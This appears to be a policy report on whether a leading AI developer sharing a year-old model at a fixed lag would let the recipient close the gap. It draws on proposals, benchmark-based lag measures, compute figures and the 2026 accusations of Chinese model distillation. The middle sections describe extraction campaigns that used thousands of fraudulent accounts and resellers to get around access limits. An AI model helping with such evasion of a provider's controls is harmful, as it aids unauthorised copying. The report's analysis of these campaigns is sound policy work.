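# Can a shared older AI model help its recipient catch up with the frontier?

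## What it means to share an older AI model at a fixed lag

Sharing at a fixed lag is a proposed arrangement in AI governance. The country or company with the most capable AI models (the sharer) would give others (the recipients) a copy of each model, or access to it, a set number of months after the model first appears. This delay is the nominal lag. With a nominal lag of twelve months, a model that appeared in March 2026 would reach recipients in March 2027. Recipients would always have a model about a year old, so the sharer would keep about a year's lead.

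Sharing an older model at a fixed lag is attractive because it is meant to keep the gap at a known size. A state that expects to fall ever further behind has a reason to race, and a leader that expects its rivals to race has a reason not to slow down. A schedule of transfers could ease both worries if the recipient ends up about as far behind as the schedule intends. But the recipient may end up closer than that, because it can use the shared model to help build a better one. Its effective lag is the number of months by which its best model then trails the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence. The erosion of the lag is the amount by which the shared model has made the effective lag shorter than the nominal lag.

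### Proposals and precedents

The closest match in the research literature is *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a July 2022 draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It models two states competing to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the contest. Each state holds a stock of discoveries, and the leader starts some number ahead. In the cooperative outcome, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to racing for good. The leader never shares the final discovery, which brings transformative AI.

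Sharing knowledge has an advantage over paying cash here. Once a leader is so far ahead that its rival cannot catch up, it has no reason to keep paying, and the rival, foreseeing this, refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. In one worked case, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, which is effectively a fixed lag, but they do not say how many months it should be.

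The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power after they promise not to build weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that critics have long suspected that this help spreads weapons technology. The same suspicion applies to shared AI models, and more strongly if the recipient continues its own research, as a plain fixed lag would allow.

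Other proposals for rival powers involve no delay. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers a promise by the United States and China to share their frontier models with each other. The essay calls this naive, since either side could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one, and recommends a joint laboratory instead. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on open research, so the two countries mainly share methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the scenario, in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, open their research to view, and pause frontier development in 2035.

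Proposals that do specify a lag in months are meant for other recipients. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would require every laboratory that deploys a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months later. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters (the numbers inside a model) and the same training data and objectives. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759. Outside researchers would use the analogs to test safety methods, and the authors chose the size so that an analog could not replace the original. A recipient of analogs would therefore be much more than three months behind the frontier.

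Some companies already release older models voluntarily. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called its "best model last year" (Jiang, *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). Musk promised to release Grok 3 within about six months and repeated the promise the following February, a year after xAI had unveiled that model (TechBriefly, 2026). This is a nominal lag of about twelve months for a public release, but the promise isn't binding. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, by contrast, were new but deliberately weaker, so they trailed in capability without any waiting period. OpenAI approved them in August 2025 partly because they were behind the closed frontier, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later.

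In 2026, the debate in Washington was more about capability levels than dates. An executive order in June called for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, which raised the question of how to treat open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Reflection AI, an American developer of such models, was among the firms that brought their own framework to the administration, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). At a meeting on the testing programme, its representative asked for exemptions based on a model's capability, according to an account in the newsletter Interconnects. Chinese open models led other open models at the time. Interconnects itself expected the government to block open releases well above the level of GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese GLM-5.2. In early August, the testing framework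 excluded open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them.

If the government exempted American open models up to the level of the best Chinese ones, the result would look like sharing at a lag. The length of the lag would depend on Chinese developers, because each stronger Chinese release would raise the limit on exempt American models. The motive would also be commercial. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

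None of these proposals specifies how many months the lag should be for a rival state, and some of those most likely to share a model oppose the idea. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage and to decide not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

### How developers make a model, and what a transfer contains

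A developer builds a modern language model in stages. In the first and largest training run, software shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, until it predicts each next piece of text well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. The run takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that chips and data centres supply. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

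In post-training, developers turn the base model into a useful one. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. At deployment, they put the finished model on their servers, add instructions, tools and filters, and open it to customers.

A sharer could hand over the product of any of these stages. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, distinguishes four ways to provide a model: hosted use over the internet, use on a device, release of the weights, and release of the weights with code and training data. The differences between them are large for a recipient that wants to catch up.

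With API access, the recipient uses the model through its owner's servers, sending text and getting text back. The owner can log every request, limit the volume, refuse certain uses and cut off access if the agreement breaks down. The owner loses that control if it shares the final weights, which are the model after post-training. The recipient can then run any number of copies on its own chips, study the model's internals and train it further, and the owner cannot take it back. Sharing the base-model weights also gives the recipient a more flexible starting point, because the recipient can do its own post-training without first undoing someone else's.

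Training data and code show the recipient how the model was made. With enough compute, the recipient could repeat the training run, change it, and do it again at a larger scale. James Landay of Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, says that open weights let the holder run a model, while open source lets them improve it and build the next one. This distinction is a little too sharp, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, but it is a fair warning against confusing having a model with knowing how to make one.

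Actual releases tend to include little besides the weights. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists only the final weights, with no base-model weights, training code or information about the data. The licence is custom, and an engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* says it has "some anti-competitive terms". Such terms may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but they would hardly restrain a foreign government. Under the analog proposal, the recipient would get a much smaller model, but also a general description of its training data and the scripts for training or distilling it.

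A recipient could build on an older model in four ways:

- Distillation: it trains a model of its own to imitate the older model's outputs.
- Synthetic data: it has the older model write, rewrite, filter or grade material for training a new one.
- Further training and scaffolding: it continues to train the received weights, or surrounds them with software that adds tools, memory and repeated attempts.
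- Research assistance: it sets the older model to work on code and experiments, so that its own researchers get more done.

API access is enough for most of this, but further training requires the weights, or at least an owner willing to run the training for the recipient.

### Reading a lag in months off test scores

Researchers infer a recipient's lag in months from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They take the recipient's best score today and look up when a frontier model first reached that score. Let F(t) be the highest score any frontier model has achieved by date t, and R(t) the recipient's highest score by the same date. The lag is then t − s, where s is the earliest date at which F(s) was at least R(t). Gan calls this the calendar lag and distinguishes it from the capability gap, which is the difference in capability itself.

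Suppose that frontier models scored 40 in January, 52 in May, 61 in September and 70 the next January. A recipient whose best model scores 52 in that second January is eight months behind. If its best model scores 56 instead, the lag depends on how it is measured, because no frontier model scored exactly 56. Counting from September, when a frontier model first passed 56, gives four months, while drawing a straight line between the May and September scores gives a little over six. Scores on a single benchmark also bunch together once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so a large difference in ability then looks like a short lag. A combined score from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, reduces this problem.

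A recipient can be behind the frontier by more than the nominal lag. Suppose the sharer releases a better model every four months and transfers each one twelve months after its release. The recipient's newest model is then twelve months old on the day of a transfer and sixteen months old just before the next. It stays within twelve months of the frontier only if the lag is counted from the release of the next better model, rather than from the release of the recipient's own model.

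A more serious ambiguity is when a model "first appears". Published measurements of the frontier usually cover only released models, because outsiders cannot test unreleased ones. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If it does so for four months, and the twelve-month lag is counted from release, the recipient gets a model sixteen months behind the sharer's own best. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a related problem for two competing firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the harder it becomes to sustain mutual restraint. A sharing agreement that ignored unreleased models would give the sharer a similar chance to build a hidden lead.

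A constant lag in months also doesn't mean a constant gap in ability. Gan's model has a scale that runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the leader covers the first half of the scale in about fifteen months and the second half in about three. Solving Gan's equation for a follower exactly six months behind gives a gap of about 0.06 at the start of that period and about 0.7 at the end. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but whenever progress accelerates, a recipient with a constant lag would fall further behind in what its models can do.

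### Recipients with and without laboratories of their own

A country with no leading laboratory gets most of the benefit from the transfer itself. Its best model becomes whatever the sharer had a year earlier, and it has few researchers and little compute to build on it. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to six months, according to an estimate in Fast Company Middle East that draws on Epoch AI's tracking. If that holds, a twelve-month-old model would be worse than one the country could download for free. The transfer would matter only if the nominal lag were shorter or developers stopped publishing strong open models.

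Such countries might also acquire laboratories. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models. If they did, a shared model would go to people able to study how it works and improve on it.

China is already in that position. Anthropic, which opposes helping, concedes that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence, although democracies have a substantial lead in compute. Such a recipient may have no use for the shared model as a product. If its own best model trails the frontier by five months, a twelve-month-old model gives it nothing better to run. Its five-month lag is also not evidence that sharing eroded the lead, because it would have been five months behind anyway. The recipient's compute matters a good deal too. In Gan's scenario,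 a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the follower has the leader's compute, the modeled time falls to 4.4 months.

It is still unclear how much an older model would help a laboratory that is already good at building its own. The House committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the finding is right, access to another developer's model can help a strong follower advance. But extraction can use the newest models on sale, while a fixed-lag recipient would be working from old ones.

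The formal models differ on whether last year's model would only guarantee the recipient a minimum level of capability or also speed up its progress. In Stafford and Trager's game, a state's chance of making a discovery is the same however much it already knows, so a gift moves the lagging state forward one step without changing its pace. In Gan's equation, the follower's research speeds up as its own models improve, so a gift good enough to raise its level would also raise its pace.

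## The case that an older model shortens the route to the frontier

Most people who argue that a leader's model can speed up a follower have China in mind. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission, and the dispute over how much this helps has produced most of the arguments that bear on sharing. Proponents argue that copying a capability takes fewer resources than discovering it, because a follower that trains on a model's outputs can skip some of the work that went into making that model. The improved model would make the next one easier to build and, once models can help with research, would also speed up the follower's researchers. If this is right, a recipient would use last year's model to finish this year's sooner, and the lag would shrink.

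### How a finished model saves work

The first developer to reach a capability has to find out what works and pay for the failed attempts, so later developers spend less. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models the consequences. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. After someone demonstrates the capability at the frontier, that cost tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if policy stays the same, so export controls and similar tools can delay its spread only for a limited time.

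Sytsma's framework is stylized and doesn't measure how fast costs fall in practice. It also applies when the leader shares nothing, because costs fall anyway. If a recipient cheaply reproduces a year-old capability, the reason may be better chips and published research rather than the shared model.

The claim about outputs bears more directly on the question. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a follower can use a stronger model. The stronger model can write new training material, lay out its reasoning step by step for the follower's model to imitate, remove errors and duplicates from data the follower already has, and grade answers during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most on hard tasks. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't take a capable model, but judging whether a large program still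 works in full after being translated into another programming language does.

The follower can keep the results and reuse them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of compute because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, saying that distillation can let Chinese developers speed up or skip certain phases of making a model, but cannot steal a model whole.

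CNAS argues that these savings compound. Reinforcement learning works only on problems that the model sometimes solves, since a model that always fails gets no reward. A model first trained on good examples solves more problems, so it can learn from harder ones and develop better strategies. Its developer can then use those gains in the next model's first training run, so that the next model starts from a higher level. CNAS calls this a flywheel, and says that a follower with access to a stronger model's outputs gains more from each cycle. Other developers in the same country can then distill from the follower's improved model. The follower also saves compute, because the leader's servers generate the data.

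Finally, a model can help with AI research itself. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that a model that codes well can generate training data, write the software for training runs and automate evaluations. A follower that acquires these skills starts the next round of development from a stronger position than it could have reached alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, adds that Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research. In the paper's pessimistic scenario for 2028, continued access to these models helps them approach parity. CNAS gives a similar warning and notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax claims one of its models helped with its own training.

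Research assistance matters more for a fixed lag than the other savings do, because it saves the recipient time every month, while a better starting point saves some months only once. Even a small increase in research speed could eventually outweigh a large head start.

Parrack (2026) takes this worry furthest in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close much or all of the gap overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying research secrets. The claim depends on that condition, and it groups together three very different methods. Stolen weights could close the gap overnight if they came from the leader's newest model, but distilled outputs still have to go through a training run.

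### The accusations of 2026

There is a good deal of evidence that followers use leaders' models in this way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the firms allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the firms from IP addresses, request metadata and traces of their infrastructure, and that the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

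In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to senators seen by Reuters (2026). The letter describes more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, which is more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to the other three firms combined. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, lists the four campaigns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

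| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding over many steps, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

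The targets fit the mechanism CNAS describes. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as the reward in its reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer already given, which produces step-by-step training examples. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

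The American government has made the strongest claim about the effect. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named StepFun and Z.AI alongside the four firms in the table, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was the core of these firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and gave them significantly shorter development timelines and lower training costs.

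China rejects the accusations. In the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) report that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The reply came ahead of planned talks between the two governments. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as standard practice there but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter.

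Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have all reported such campaigns, also have a stake in the outcome because they compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also favours tighter export controls on chips and uses the campaigns to argue for them. However, the accusations could also hurt Anthropic commercially. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned share offering, and investors may worry about a product that rivals can copy.

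People who want to help a follower also think distillation works. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes that the United States let India, as a trusted partner, distill American models so that the two countries can offer an alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

### How much time the outputs saved

Anthropic writes that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time" that independent development would take. To support the accusation, its February statement gives the number of exchanges and accounts involved, which shows how much the firms wanted the outputs, but it gives no measurement of the time saved.

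CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset behind DeepSeek's R1 model held about 6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. CNAS says the extracted tokens exceed this by orders of magnitude even after division among the three firms, but an equal division would give each firm roughly 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset. The firms' shares were also unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length, which is less than the R1 dataset. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges.

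More data also does not guarantee a better model. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions against the firms, acknowledge that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training, and that the resulting model does not always improve. They call the size of the transfer unclear and disputed.

CNAS also argues that these firms are capable and face fierce competition, so using distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it did not help them. Their use of it is reasonable evidence of some benefit. It is weaker evidence of a large one, because the outputs may have been cheap enough to be worth buying even if they saved only a few weeks. The American agencies say that Chinese firms cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams.

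A direct test of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS concedes that outsiders lack the starting model, the firm's own data and the distilled data, and that training runs on this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't establish the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical subjects such as programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but Chinese developers may also have chosen to concentrate on commercially useful skills. SCSP likewise says that converging benchmark scores cannot show how much of the progress comes from Chinese engineering and how much from copying.

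People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner's view is closer to theirs. She told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they can follow so quickly. Her view deserves more weight than the official's because she accepts the evidence of distillation campaigns but finds that it doesn't establish how much they helped.

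Anthropic comes closest to estimating the effect in months. It puts American models at least several months ahead today, and says a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible by 2028 if the United States acts against both distillation and evasion of chip controls. Anthropic evidently thinks that acting on both would add much of a year or more to the lead. But the figure is a projection, and it doesn't separate the effect of access to models from that of access to chips, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient.

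In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide what makes Chinese models capable into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part includes smuggled compute, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers, and research help from American models. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix. They also ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down: a follower that relies mainly on homegrown capabilities would keep advancing, while one that relies on the leader's models would have less to draw on.

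A shared model directly supplies only two of the items on the list, distillation and help with research. Progress that comes from smuggled chips or from the recipient's own researchers should therefore not count as erosion.

### If the model is a year old and the recipient holds its weights

The alleged campaigns involved current models, access through an API and firms with strong teams of their own. A transfer at a fixed lag would involve an older model, and perhaps a different form of access.

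Parts of the case are stronger when the recipient holds the weights, because the owner can no longer limit or refuse requests. The recipient can also read the model's full reasoning, which many American developers hide from customers to prevent copying. Toner explains that companies guard weights above everything else because whoever obtains them has the model's capabilities without needing the world-class team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. For a country without a leading laboratory, the weights are a far better starting point than a collection of outputs.

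Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This supports the idea that a shared model saves work, even for strong developers. It is weaker evidence that a shared model helps its recipient reach the frontier, since a developer can build a good product on a model without using it to train a better one.

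The claim about saving compute is weaker when the recipient holds the weights. When a Chinese firm queries Claude, the model runs on someone else's chips. A recipient with the weights must run the model on its own chips, which it then can't use for training and experiments. If the recipient is short of compute, API access to an older model might therefore be more useful for generating data than the weights, as long as the sharer allowed enough queries.

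The age of the model matters more. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently because it expected to learn more from the newer model. But older models still have some use in training others. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents included a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. They had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 21 months before the paper appeared.

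That is the review's best example of an old model still saving someone work, but the student models in such projects tend to be small and to learn narrow skills. In an earlier paper from the same university, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. A recipient that only imitated last year's model would also depend on others' breakthroughs.

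The flywheel effect is also weaker for a strong recipient. CNAS assumes that the leader's model is better than the follower's own. If the follower already has a better model than the shared one, that model is probably the better base for further training and the better teacher on most tasks. The shared model could still help where it is unusually strong, or if the follower can learn a useful design from its weights.

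In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals finished weights and research secrets but never fully closes the gap, because it lacks compute. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, recalls that China is about six months behind before the theft of one model and about two months behind afterwards, with slower progress from then on. The numbers are invented, but the sudden gain makes sense only because the stolen model is newer than anything China has, so a twelve-month-old model would not produce the same jump.

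Whether the shared model would speed up the recipient's research depends on what else its researchers could use. If they can already reach the newest Claude or GPT models through resellers, last year's model is a worse assistant, though nobody can switch it off. If the sharer first shuts down that access, the older model may become the best assistant they have, but their research could still be slower than it is today because they would have lost the newer models.

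## The case that most of the lag survives

Sceptics mostly accept that followers learn from leaders' models, but they doubt that this saves much time. A follower still has to run its own experiments and train its own model, and both take compute that it may not have. A student model that imitates its teacher should also end up about as good as the teacher, while the leader works with a newer model. If the sceptics are right, a recipient with a twelve-month-old model would stay behind by most of those twelve months.

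### Three ways to make up for a lack of compute

The most careful version of this argument is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It concerns developers with about a tenth of their rivals' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A developer in that position can keep up only by getting more out of each chip. It can invent better methods faster than its rivals, reproduce their methods, or use their models, mainly by training on the outputs.

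Epoch AI judges each approach by whether it helps the developer with little compute more than the developer with a lot. If both double their efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold.

Followers probably don't have an advantage in invention. Scarcity does push small developers to find savings, and a failed idea costs less when the training run is small. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

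Reproducing other people's methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leaders also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish their weights and methods.

Epoch AI expects only one approach, using a rival's model, to help followers much more than leaders, and it calls the evidence patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so distillation explains at most a sixfold saving in data, and it is unclear how much compute that represents. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that using rivals' models narrows a tenfold compute gap "several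 times" without closing it. If "several" means three to five, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get results like those of a developer with a third to a half of it.

That guess is about the newest models on sale. A year-old teacher model should save less, although Epoch AI gives no figure for one. However, a shared model would do well on Epoch AI's test of who benefits, because any technical benefit goes to the recipient. The sharer has already had the model for a year and learns nothing new by handing it over.

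### Why compute limits the recipient

Developers spend most of their R&D compute on finding out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About a tenth of that went to the final training runs behind its released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent totals of $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Together, the two companies spent less on all their R&D compute than OpenAI spent on final runs.

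MiniMax and Z.ai could already learn from American models and published research, yet they still spent most of their compute on things other than final runs. This weakens the other side's best argument, which is that a developer that already knew what worked could skip the experiments and, at OpenAI's ratio, would need only a tenth of the budget. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs might mean that followers need fewer experiments, especially as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. But that share falls to about 12% without MiniMax's Hailuo models, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. A recipient of weights would also get the successful design but no record of the failed experiments, so it would know less than the sharer about what to try next.

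Training also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new run, while the leader kept advancing. Under a fixed lag, the recipient would also receive newer models during those months. Suppose frequent transfers keep it exactly twelve months behind. If it spends three months building on one shared model, it has to improve that model by more than three months' worth of frontier progress, or the newest transferred model will be at least as good. To end up ten months behind, it has to improve the model by five months' worth.

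Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to shortcut. Nathan Lambert, whose estimate of the extracted tokens CNAS used, explains in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the model in training has to produce its own attempts at each task, since training strengthens or weakens what that model itself does. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers cannot replace them. Developers now rely on several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to another Interconnects post, Z.ai made GLM-5 by training the base model on examples, then applying reinforcement learning for reasoning, for long tasks with tools, and for general use. A recipient with the shared weights could continue reinforcement learning from them, but its own chips would have to generate the attempts.

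Finally, a recipient that served a large shared model to its whole population would have fewer chips left for research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). API access would avoid this problem, and might even free some of the chips the recipient uses to serve its own models.

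### How large the compute gap is

The gap between the United States and China varies widely depending on what one counts. The figures below come, in order, from Denain and Wu; from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*; from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans; and from Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

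| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's yearly research compute | OpenAI: $5 billion | MiniMax: $141 million | 35 |
| One very large AI data centre | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: 81,000 | 14 |
| One chipmaker's output in 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | 26 |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts | about 2 |

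China evidently has buildings and electricity. What it lacks is advanced chips, mainly because of American export controls.

Horinger is a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on its buildings and estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to infer that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 90% confidence interval for its computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

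Huawei's output is unlikely to catch up soon. The company is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's software is also less mature, so the gap in practice is probably larger. When DeepSeek used Huawei chips, training of its next model fell behind schedule, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

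But the gap in models is much shorter than the gap in data centres. In Epoch AI's data, the world's largest site in August 2024 was a Google one with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger reached that level two years later. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. Chinese developers must therefore be making up for much of their disadvantage, whether through efficient methods, rented or smuggled chips, or American models. Compute clearly isn't the only thing that matters, but the comparison doesn't show how much the American models contribute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, but that estimate doesn't separate the two effects either.

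### Whether imitation stops at the teacher's level

When a developer trains a model to reproduce a teacher's answers, no example is better than the teacher's best answer, so the student should level off near the teacher's ability, usually somewhat below it if the student is smaller. Epoch AI therefore says that only invention gives a follower a chance of overtaking the frontier, although catching up by other means makes it easier to overtake later.

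A recipient that holds the shared weights gains very little from training a model that only matches the teacher, because it already has the teacher. At most, it would get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and it would remain just as far behind the frontier. But to reduce the lag, the recipient only has to surpass a year-old model, which is much easier than overtaking the frontier.

Lambert thinks that fast iteration and good data can take a student model past its teacher, although he is sceptical about distillation in general. In February, he recalled in Interconnects that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, probably Sonnet 3.5, was for a time ahead of the company's larger Opus model. He attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to say that Chinese models could never pass American ones because they rely on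 distillation, though he considers it unlikely that they will.

The example shows surpassing a teacher is possible, but Anthropic had advantages a recipient would lack. It had made the teacher, knew how it had done so, and had plenty of compute and data for further training. The only advantage a recipient would fully share is the right to use the teacher's weights however it liked.

Lambert sees distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since some of the computation runs on the rival's chips. In February he thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would make a negligible difference to its next model, but that the much larger numbers from Moonshot AI and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. Even so, he didn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training results, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

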